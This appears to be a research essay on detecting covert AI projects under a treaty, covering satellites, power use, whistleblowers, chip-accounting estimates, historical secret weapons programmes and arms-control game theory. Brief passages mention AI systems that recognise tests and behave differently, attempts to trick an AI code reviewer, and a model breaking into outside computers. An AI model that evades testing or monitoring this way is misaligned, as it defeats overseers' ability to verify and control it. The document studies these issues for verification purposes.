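Satellites can photograph a site without its owner's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, although in China the substation is often inside a building.

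Scher and Thiergart also suggest infrared images, which can reveal a building that stays at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. They mention existing methods for detecting underground construction as well. But they doubt that satellites can tell an AI data center from any other data center, so a government could present a new site as ordinary cloud storage.

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. It becomes less distinctive at smaller sites:

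| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What the site resembles | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large water-cooled plant | Other large data centers and cryptocurrency mines | 11 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Roughly 300 to 1,300 data centers worldwide | Under 5 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | About 6 weeks |
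| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | About 15 months |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban most training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100 chips running at 25 percent of their peak speed could break that ban within two months, and it could look like a hotel from above.

A site with 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

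*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, but that conclusion rests on one small experiment. Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a 10-megawatt building can now hold well over 10,000 H100-equivalents.

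Electricity records can reveal a data center that satellites miss, because data centers use nearly the same amount of power day and night. Investigators could check every customer that draws a steady 10 megawatts, though these would also include factories and some of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Far too many customers draw a steady 0.1 megawatts for investigators to check them all. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which they are unlikely to get if the country's own government runs the project.

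All these thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A project could also spread its chips across many small sites, but large training runs work best when chips sit close together and exchange data quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful run across separate locations reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers instead would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, more than any government could gather in secret.

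That is reassuring about the largest models, but 0.1 percent of Grok 4's training run is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, already half the limit in MIRI's draft. Small experiments are even easier to spread out, because each can run at a different site without exchanging data with the others.

### People who might talk

In the June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher lists 28 methods that governments could use to check compliance. Eight target covert projects, 12 are for organisations registered with inspectors, and five are for registered chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher ranked the methods in each group by informally judging their costs and benefits.

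Whistleblowers come first among the methods for finding covert projects, followed by intelligence gathering on known suspects and then the search for unknown ones. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum for themselves and their families. Including families could matter a great deal in an authoritarian state, where the government might punish relatives who stayed behind.

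Intelligence agencies could look for chip rentals and unusual hiring, intercept messages and recruit people close to a suspect organisation. Police could run sting operations, in which an officer pretends to recruit for a forbidden project and sees who accepts. International inspectors could interview researchers or search buildings under a warrant. Lie detectors are among the weakest options, because scientists have not established that they work reliably. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look, however.

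The small number of AI experts makes a hidden project easier to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. An agency could plausibly track the most important of these people and notice if several disappeared from public work at once. However, a group that only wanted to fine-tune an open-weight model for mass killing might not need any of them.

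*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make trusted human sources more important because it will make technical spying cheap and spread large amounts of false information. If that is right, satellites and intercepts will not make up for a shortage of sources inside a hidden project.

Scher ranks these methods by judgment, because nobody has tried them on a secret AI project. Intelligence agencies have missed weapons programmes and reported others that did not exist. Scher also concludes that data centers unknown to the authorities are the most difficult challenge. A secret data center can run both experiments and AI systems that devise new ones.

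### How many chips would escape

Each side in this debate has estimated how many chips could stay hidden, but the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Share of the world's stock | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that public sources could not trace to an owner | About 1 million chips | 5% of 20.2 million | Subtracting traceable chips from production |
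| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 3% | Alleged diversions and grey-market sales |
| Chips that inspectors would not locate under Plan A | 3 million H100-equivalents | 1.5% of 200 million | Customer records and the size of data centers |
| Chips that China could divert before a Plan A deal without clear evidence reaching the United States | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 0.1–1.4% of 200 million | A model, with an 80 percent range |
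| The covert project in one branch of the Plan A scenario | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.25% of 200 million | An assumption in the story |
| Chips that would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.05–2.5% of 20.2 million | One MIRI researcher's guess |

Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. A covert project with 500,000 would have 0.25 percent of them, a sixth of the 1.5 percent that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. The figures are compatible because the 1.5 percent includes every chip that inspectors fail to locate, not just those in a single covert project. Some of the missing chips would presumably be in small companies with poor records.

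The 1.5 percent figure also looks more like a cautious limit than a best guess. It is just above the estimated range for what China could divert, which is 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 percent, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later.

Astral Codex Ten somewhat confusingly applies the 98.5 percent figure both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone. If China had a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5 percent of its share would be only 300,000 H100-equivalents. A project with 500,000 would then have to hide more of China's chips than the plan expects, or get some from abroad.

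The plan assumes that the United States does its part competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. Today's export controls have done worse, since smugglers have moved about 3 percent of the world's stock of chips into one country. A joint agreement should do better, because both governments would send auditors to the chip factories. But chips smuggled years earlier would be missing from the records, and a government that started hiding chips sooner could hide more.

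Plan A predicts that a covert project would advance slowly because it would have so little compute. In its scenario, about half of the world's chips do AI research, so the hidden project would have about 0.5 percent as much compute as all other AI research combined. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage even with the full 1.5 percent.

This argument is about a race to superintelligence, where a project's share of compute matters. Someone who wants to cause mass harm doesn't need to overtake the rest of the world, so the absolute amount of compute matters more. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, a project could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in under seven weeks. With 10,000, the lowest figure in the MIRI researcher's guess, the same run would take more than six years.

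Satellites may still find a large stock of chips that is missing from the records. They can reliably find a site that uses about 10 megawatts, and 500,000 H100s would use about 500 megawatts. Newer chips would use less power for the same amount of computing, but the project would still have to hide several very large buildings or dozens of medium-sized ones. A stock near the bottom of the MIRI range is much harder to find and is probably still enough for many specialised systems.

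The MIRI researcher expects hidden chips to become less of a problem as they wear out, though there is a lack of good data on how long they last. Better algorithms, however, would let the remaining chips do more. Suppose a fifth of the hidden chips failed every year. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate of about threefold a year, and the project could use the improvements, the remaining chips could still do 2.4 times as much as the full stock could a year earlier. If a ban on research cut the rate of progress to a third, the gain would be only about 15 percent a year. Whether the passage of time helps the inspectors therefore depends mostly on whether governments can restrict research.

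### How much research fits on a few chips

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also works at MIRI, examined how much compute researchers needed to develop better algorithms. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then used each innovation's original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

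Scher's figure that about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s comes from this study. MIRI's statement that chip controls would block only a third of the innovations also comes from it, and uses the draft treaty's cut-off of 16 H100s. A cap on total operations, set at the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

Some of the most important ideas needed very little computation. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could repeat them in under six hours. Another nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a full model. Even these could require many chips for a short time. For example,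 developing ZeRO, a method of dividing training among chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed roughly doubled. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. That is well above the limit in MIRI's draft, but a site that size is still too small for satellites to identify reliably.

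Barnett counted only published experiments, so failed attempts are missing. The papers also often left out the larger tests that came later. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, for instance if the large model would have learned the same thing anyway. Scher cites research which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depended on the scale of training. A team that wants to advance the frontier therefore needs large tests, which investigators are more likely to notice.

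The study could also overstate how much compute researchers need, because those it examined had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. Barnett expects people under a strict cap to run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. The data also exclude closed models and training methods used after the main phase. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that a limit on chips alone would not stop research.

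### When AI systems replace the researchers

Today a secret AI project usually needs both experts and compute, and either can reveal it. Scher argues that once AI can do most of the research, a project will need only compute.

A secret project is less likely to be reported if fewer people know its purpose. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 63 percent if 100 people know and about 10 percent if ten do. The real difference could be even larger, because a leader who needs only ten people can choose the most loyal.

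AI systems doing the research would still leave some traces. They have to run on chips, and the project would have to steal, download or train a model good enough to do the work. If it rented monitored chips, inspectors could use software to look for forbidden research in the models' inputs and outputs. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems this closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would give strong assurance only if it covered nearly every useful cluster. Small models can even run on consumer hardware.

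A secret project would still involve some people, including the officials who approved it and the workers who built and powered the site. An electrician might know only that a warehouse uses a surprising amount of power. That could lead investigators to the building, but they would need other evidence to show what it was for.

Plan A expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and verification technology will make it possible to be very confident that no covert project exists. Today's lie detectors don't support that confidence, and the better ones don't exist yet. Plan A also considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins after AI has started to automate AI research. In its scenario, the deal starts a year before AI can automate coding.

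Stopping open research would make it harder to judge how dangerous a hidden project had become. One proposal is to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as the authorities thought a hidden project might have, and see how far it got. The MIRI researcher who discusses this idea has mixed feelings about it, because a shadow project could show governments what to look for but might also create the dangerous system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

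### A hidden purpose at a known site

A covert project may be able to hide in an openly registered data center. For example, a health ministry could register a data center with 10,000 chips for drug discovery, while a small team inside uses it to train a model to help kill large numbers of people. The chips would match the sales records, and the satellite images and electricity bills would look normal.

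Finding this project is different from finding an unknown site. Checking the training log could show that the ministry used more compute than it reported, but the project might stay within the declared amount. Testing the finished model may also miss its purpose, because some AI systems can recognise a test and behave differently.

Several of Scher's methods for registered organisations might help. Inspectors could require an AI system to read all research code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. They would have to check that the organisation had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. They could also ask at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden work was under way. These statements would be cheap to collect, and signing a false one could itself be a crime, but Scher thinks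 this method would fail against a highly competent adversary.

These methods are better suited to enforcing a ban on particular kinds of research than a ban on harmful purposes. A reviewer can recognise a new training technique from the code, but the code for a model that predicts poisons may not show how its makers intend to use it. Evidence from outside the data center, such as laboratory purchases that make no sense for a drug company, might show this.

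## What past secret weapons programmes show

There is no known case of a secret project to build destructive AI. The closest evidence comes from secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes run by governments and other groups. Outsiders discovered most of the known secret nuclear programmes before they produced a bomb. They were much less successful at detecting the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which the government hid inside a civilian industry, as a government might hide destructive AI.

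### Ten attempts to hide a nuclear bomb

The political scientist Vipin Narang's 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* classifies how 29 countries explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Many only hedged, developing useful technology while putting off the decision to build a bomb. Those that decided to build one took one of three routes. Powerful countries such as the United States sprinted, because nobody could easily stop them. Some weaker countries built their bombs under the protection of a major power that tolerated the work. The rest hid their programmes, hoping to finish before anyone intervened.

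Switzer (2024), in a review of Narang's book, counts ten countries that tried to build the bomb in secret, of which only South Africa succeeded. Narang's own table supports this, listing Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia as having hidden a programme. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* reports, as the book does, that 19 countries tried to build a bomb and ten succeeded. The figure of 19 looks slightly off, because the table lists only 18 countries that went beyond hedging.

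The success rate depends on how Narang classifies a few programmes. Pakistan hid its work from 1972 to 1979, when the United States cut off aid over its enrichment plant. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and American pressure eased. Narang therefore counts Pakistan as a protected country during the years in which it finished its bomb. He also counts Israel as protected, although it had told American officials that its reactor was a textile factory. Counting both as secret programmes that succeeded would give three successes in 11 attempts instead of one in ten. Algeria is also a doubtful case, because it is unclear whether it wanted a bomb.

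Reviewers have criticised the theory more than the count of known attempts at hiding that failed. Switzer calls the theory a heuristic rather than a testable statistical model. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, objects that it leaves out the many countries that never seriously considered nuclear weapons, so it can't explain their restraint. Neither objection changes the count.

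South Africa's success was also less secret than the count suggests. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, probably from satellite pictures. American officials had no evidence of their own but soon agreed. Several governments threatened South Africa with serious consequences, and it abandoned the site that month. It had not yet made any uranium suitable for a bomb.

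South Africa then sped up the work in greater secrecy and had its first bomb in 1979. In 1983 the CIA had no direct evidence of weapons work after 1977, though it believed the country either had bombs or could quickly assemble them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed the programme in 1993. It had hidden its progress well, but other governments had good reason to suspect the programme about two years before the first bomb.

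Hiding a programme also slows it down, which gives outsiders longer to find it. Taiwan, for example, tried to extract plutonium in small laboratories because a full-sized plant would have been too visible. By Narang's dates, the ten countries hid their programmes for between four and 22 years, with a median of eight and a half.

### How accurate intelligence estimates were

Alexander Bollfrass, another political scientist, checked what intelligence agencies had told their governments about foreign nuclear programmes. In *The Half-Lives of Others*, he used archives and newly declassified documents to compare American, British, East German and other European estimates, mainly of programmes in West Germany, China, India, Argentina and Pakistan.

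In a summary for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research, Bollfrass reports that British and American estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time. Agencies in continental Europe got half of theirs wrong. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. The American claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion were a major exception.

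An agency can have a high rate of correct estimates and still miss most secret programmes. Suppose five countries out of 100 have a secret programme. An agency that clears all 100 is right 95 percent of the time and misses every programme. Bollfrass studied countries that agencies had some reason to watch, so the real figures are more informative than in this example, but they still mix easy judgments with hard ones.

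The result also depends on how a researcher scores vague predictions. Bollfrass's later article, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, covers American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina. It includes only full assessments that reached senior decision-makers, which excludes most routine reports. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded its first nuclear device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, even though the test would have badly surprised a minister who relied on it.

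Early American assessments look less accurate in other research. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines nearly 200 assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons. About 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s, apparently because analysts learned from their mistakes. Earlier studies found that American forecasts usually exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons. These results are compatible with Bollfrass's if analysts at first expected too many countries to want the bomb, and later failed to see how far the real programmes had progressed.

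Three of Bollfrass's findings bear on what governments could do about AI. Estimates were better where international inspectors had stricter powers, even if they only checked declared sites. Estimates were worse for large and complex programmes, and for programmes that imported a lot of technology, even though foreign purchases can leave a trail. British and American agencies watched Pakistan's A. Q. Khan begin by importing parts, but they still underestimated how quickly Pakistan was advancing.

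The finding on inspections may partly reflect which countries accept them, because a government with nothing to hide is more willing to let inspectors in and is easier to judge correctly. Still, Bollfrass found that analysts learned a lot from the particular restrictions a government refused.

### Four programmes from start to halt

The four cases below include two nuclear programmes, one biological programme and a cult that used chemical weapons.

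| Programme | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1928, with a large secret expansion from 1971–72 | Thin intelligence in the 1970s; an anthrax outbreak in 1979 | A defector in October 1989 | A Russian decree in April 1992, which outsiders have never fully verified |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons | Secret uranium enrichment from the early 1980s | Suspicious purchases in the late 1980s | Mid-1991, after the Gulf War | War and inspections in 1991 |
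| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2005–2006 | Photographs in spring 2007 | An Israeli air strike in September 2007 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons | 1990 | Mid-1994 | Traces of sarin in November 1994 | Police raids in March 1995, after two deadly attacks |

### Biopreparat and the anthrax leak

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just as it was agreeing to ban such weapons. It set up Biopreparat, a large organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but took secret orders from the Defence Ministry. Some of the civilian work was real, which made the cover more convincing.

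Each secret activity in the Soviet biological weapons programme had a cover story, which officials called a legend. A local official who became curious about an institute would hear that it did secret defensive research (Zilinskas, 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*). Most of the scientists and technicians did not know the programme's overall purpose. At Vector, a virus research institute in Siberia, only 30 of about 4,200 staff were cleared to know about the offensive work. Others may have guessed, and Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, later suggested that only a child could have failed to understand.

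In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a large Soviet city, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and protested repeatedly, but they couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. The cause remained in doubt for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, researchers showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

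US intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified official records.

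The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. The public did not learn of his defection until 1994. The United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990, and the Soviet government denied everything. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, delivered the written denial to the foreign ministry. By Alibek's account, a deputy foreign minister replied that nothing in the denial was true.

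Soviet leaders had begun to scale the programme back before Pasechnik defected. In 1986 they discussed destroying their stocks, because they expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. But they allowed advanced research to continue. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. Foreign experts visited some civilian sites but never gained access to the main military laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can be sure that all the work stopped.

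### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium, an effort that grew after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. They did notice Iraq's attempts to buy equipment abroad. In March 1990 British customs officers at Heathrow airport seized electrical parts bound for Iraq that could have helped to trigger a nuclear bomb.

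These clues revealed Iraq's ambition but not the size of its programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. A survey for the US Air Force later reported that inspectors had found more than 20, including 16 main facilities. A defector's description of the electromagnets helped the inspectors know what to look for.

Iraq had not yet made enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Narang thinks it might eventually have succeeded if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. The war and the inspections that followed stopped the programme early, but other countries had gone to war over Kuwait and did not yet know about most of the programme.

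### Syria's reactor

Syria built a nuclear reactor with North Korean help in the desert near the Euphrates. Workers disguised it with a plain outer building and buried the pipes that would bring cooling water. According to a 2008 US intelligence briefing, American agencies received signs in 2005 of nuclear cooperation at an unidentified site, and the following year they picked out the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was.

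In spring 2007 the United States and Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building. They showed a reactor much like one in North Korea. Israeli agents had reportedly copied pictures from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the site on 6 September, about six months later.

Narang told MIT that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, "came within weeks of the finish line". This is fair if Narang meant a working reactor. A bomb would have taken much longer, because Syria would have had to run the reactor for many months and then extract plutonium from the used fuel. Nobody has publicly identified a plant where it could have extracted the plutonium. For this reason, American officials in 2008 had low confidence that Syria had a wider weapons programme, although they had high confidence that the building was a reactor.

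The reactor's purpose was easier to infer than a data center's would be. It had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so its most likely purpose was to produce plutonium. Even so, analysts needed pictures from inside to be sure what it was.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with thousands of members, considerable wealth and several trained scientists. From 1990 it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths. In summer 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but used a strain meant for vaccines. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials visited but did not discover the cause.

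The cult began making sarin, a nerve agent, later that year. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, eventually killing eight people. Police first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims. In July people living near the cult's compound reported a strange gas, and in November police found traces left by sarin in the soil there. A newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995.

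The cult responded by destroying most of its sarin. Police planned large raids for 22 March, and the cult's leaders learned they were coming. On 20 March members released a hastily made, impure batch of sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The investigation came too late to prevent the attack but probably made it less deadly, because the cult had already destroyed its better sarin.

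Aum's legal status as a religious organisation made the police cautious, and they weren't looking for a group that made its own nerve agents. The case shows that a government may not easily find a project on its own territory, even when it has a capable police force and, as Japan did, a foul-smelling building and an earlier attack to investigate.

### How often an insider exposed the project

A willing insider provided the decisive evidence in only one of the four cases, the Soviet one, and helped considerably in Iraq. Public accounts say the photographs of the inside of the Syrian building were stolen, not provided by a defector. No insider exposed Aum's weapons in time. In 1990 a member who had fallen out with the leaders sent police a map to the grave of a child the cult had murdered, but the police found nothing in their first search.

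Taiwan is a clearer success. It had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its scientists fitted a hidden door in a pool of used reactor fuel so they could remove rods without inspectors knowing. Inspectors found the door in the 1970s, and Taiwan carried on in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. The American government then made Taiwan shut down the reactor. It had unusual influence over Taiwan, which depended on American support against China.

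The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concludes that human sources are the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons. It recommends that inspectors hold confidential interviews and suggests that countries make it illegal to work on a banned programme or to keep quiet about one. It adds that leaders can screen their staff but can never be certain that everyone will stay loyal.

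But insiders tend to come forward late. Pasechnik defected about 17 years after the Soviet expansion began, and Chang left about 14 years into Taiwan's secret programme. Counting the Soviet programme from that expansion, the four main cases plus Taiwan and South Africa ran for a total of about 58 years before they were exposed or, in South Africa's case, had a bomb. Three important insiders came forward in that time, or about one every 19 years. At that rate, a two-year AI project would have only a one in ten chance of producing such an insider. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a short project could finish before anyone talks.

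### Programmes that nobody found

These figures leave out programmes that remain secret. If two other countries had built a bomb without anyone finding out, the success rate would rise from one in ten to three in twelve. The figures may also leave out programmes that a country's own leaders or a foreign government quietly ended.

There are probably few successful nuclear weapons programmes that remain unknown, because a bomb deters enemies only if they know or suspect that it exists. South Africa planned to reveal its bombs in stages if it faced a serious threat. A government or cult that wanted to use biological weapons without being identified would have no such reason to reveal them, so the record of biological programmes is probably much less complete. Much of what is known about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from a few people who chose to speak. Zilinskas notes that most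 of them worked for Biopreparat, and that little is known about the larger military part of the programme. Under Russian law, people who reveal the programme's secrets can go to prison.

The known cases are also too few to support a precise success rate, though they are better evidence of how secrecy fails. Even if Narang's ten attempts were a random sample, one success would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. They aren't a random sample, and the methods of finding programmes changed greatly between the 1970s and the 2000s.

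### How AI projects differ

Nuclear programmes need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can compare the amounts of product and waste from making either. In an example from the National Research Council, an enrichment plant turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms suitable for weapons and 996 kilograms of waste. If the records show that much waste but only 2 kilograms of product, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Compute accounting applies a similar idea to AI, but no fixed amount of computation makes a model dangerous.

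Inspectors can also examine some nuclear equipment to learn what it did years ago. Some reactors contain graphite, and neutrons gradually change the impurities in it. Scientists could measure those impurities to estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium production to within about 2 percent. In a big programme, even that margin is large. For the 76 tonnes that American reactors at Hanford reportedly made, it would be about 1.5 tonnes, enough for nearly 190 bombs at 8 kilograms each. A used AI chip doesn't ordinarily keep even a rough record of the models it trained, so inspectors need to install meters and keep logs from the start.

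A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and even South Africa's preparations for a test exposed its weapons programme. But developers can test an AI model inside a building without producing anything a satellite or seismometer would detect. An accident might reveal the model, for example if it broke into outside computers. The builder could then blame criminals or an ordinary software fault, as Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

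Large AI projects are easier to see than small biological ones. A large data center's cooling equipment and power use reveal it, whereas Aum made its weapons in ordinary-looking buildings. A small project that fine-tunes an existing model is at least as hard for outsiders to detect as Aum's work was, since it needs no chemicals that smell or poison the soil. The National Research Council estimates that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and copies of the finished model are even easier to hide.

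Biopreparat is the closest precedent for a government hiding destructive AI in a registered data center. Outsiders could see many of its buildings, but its equipment had peaceful uses, and they had no proof of what the work was for.

Bollfrass's findings suggest that regular visits to declared data centers would help spy agencies judge what a country was doing elsewhere, though Iraq misled inspectors who saw only what it had declared. But agencies were worse at judging programmes that relied on imports, and most countries import their AI chips. AI projects can also move much faster than the programmes Bollfrass and Narang studied. A spy agency had several years to work out what Syria was building, while a team with enough chips could train a large model in a few months.

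## Why states refuse the inspections that would expose secret work

Inspectors inside a foreign laboratory could learn in a week what a spy agency might not discover before an AI project finished, but governments rarely let them in. Some have a weapon to hide, but even a government that has kept every promise may refuse, because inspectors would also see things they weren't sent to check.

Baker and colleagues warn that states might not limit their own advanced AI if they can't trust rivals to do the same. Each government therefore has a reason to demand inspections of its rivals, but it also has a reason to resist being inspected itself, because inspections could expose it to spying.

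Arms races cost both sides money that a negotiated deal could save, yet such deals are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes this to a "transparency–security trade-off". Inspections have to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that they weaken the inspected state. The more usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but holds back because that much access could weaken it.

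### When a deal can work without inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state (the builder) could develop a weapon in secret while a rival watches. The rival could respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own. Under a deal, the builder refrains from developing the weapon, and the rival rewards it with a better share of whatever they are disputing. The rival stops the reward if it catches the builder cheating.

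Time passes in equal periods. A deal without inspections is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain in the next period is worth now, as a fraction of the same gain today | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret work completes the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance that the rival detects a period of secret work that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
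| k | The cost to the builder of one period's work | 0.1 |
| S | What the two sides together save by keeping the deal instead of arming or fighting | 0.5 |
| W | What the builder can expect once it has the weapon | W − V = 5 |
| V | What the builder can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon | See above |

Everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, or 10 over all future periods when δ is 0.9. In this example, the builder would gain half of that total from the weapon, while arming or fighting would waste a twentieth of it. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

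The right side of the condition is what the builder expects to gain from one period of cheating, which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.35. The left side is the reward it expects to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the rival detects the work first. This is 0.45 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.35 when τ is about 0.75. The rival must detect cheating about 75 percent of the time in each period.

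If the chance of completing the weapon in a period rises to λ = 0.2, the expected gain from cheating rises to 0.8. The expected loss is at most 0.45, so even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating. With the other numbers unchanged, certain detection stops being enough once λ passes about 0.12.

Coe and Vaynman's general results assume that periods are short, so one period's work costs little and rarely succeeds, and the rival can react quickly. The faster project doesn't meet this assumption, but more frequent checks can fix that. Suppose the rival checks twice as often, and each half-period carries half the cost and its share of the risk. A deal then becomes possible again if each check detects cheating about 94 percent of the time. For an AI project that might take only months, nearly continuous monitoring would be more useful than a very thorough annual visit.

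The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because the rival might punish a state that had complied. Inspectors of AI work could easily raise false alarms, because so much of that work is dual-use.

### When inspectors have to come in

If spies and satellites don't detect enough, the builder can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections give the rival no military benefit, the two sides can always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. With good enough monitoring, the rival would learn of cheating almost at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Neither side would take a military risk by signing, and both would save money.

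Real inspections do help the rival, which might learn where to aim its missiles or whom to recruit. If it learns enough, it may prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Inspections therefore have to be intrusive enough to reach the 75 percent in the example, but not so intrusive that the rival would rather attack. If an attack becomes attractive at 60 percent, no inspection scheme will work.

Even a small gain to the rival from inspections can prevent a deal. Suppose that, without inspections, a conflict would be worth 5.5 to the rival and 4 to the builder, which fits the example. Under Coe and Vaynman's second condition, the deal would fail if inspections raised the rival's figure above about 5.6. The builder refuses because the rival can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. Where both sides can arm and inspect, a severe trade-off for either is enough to prevent a deal.

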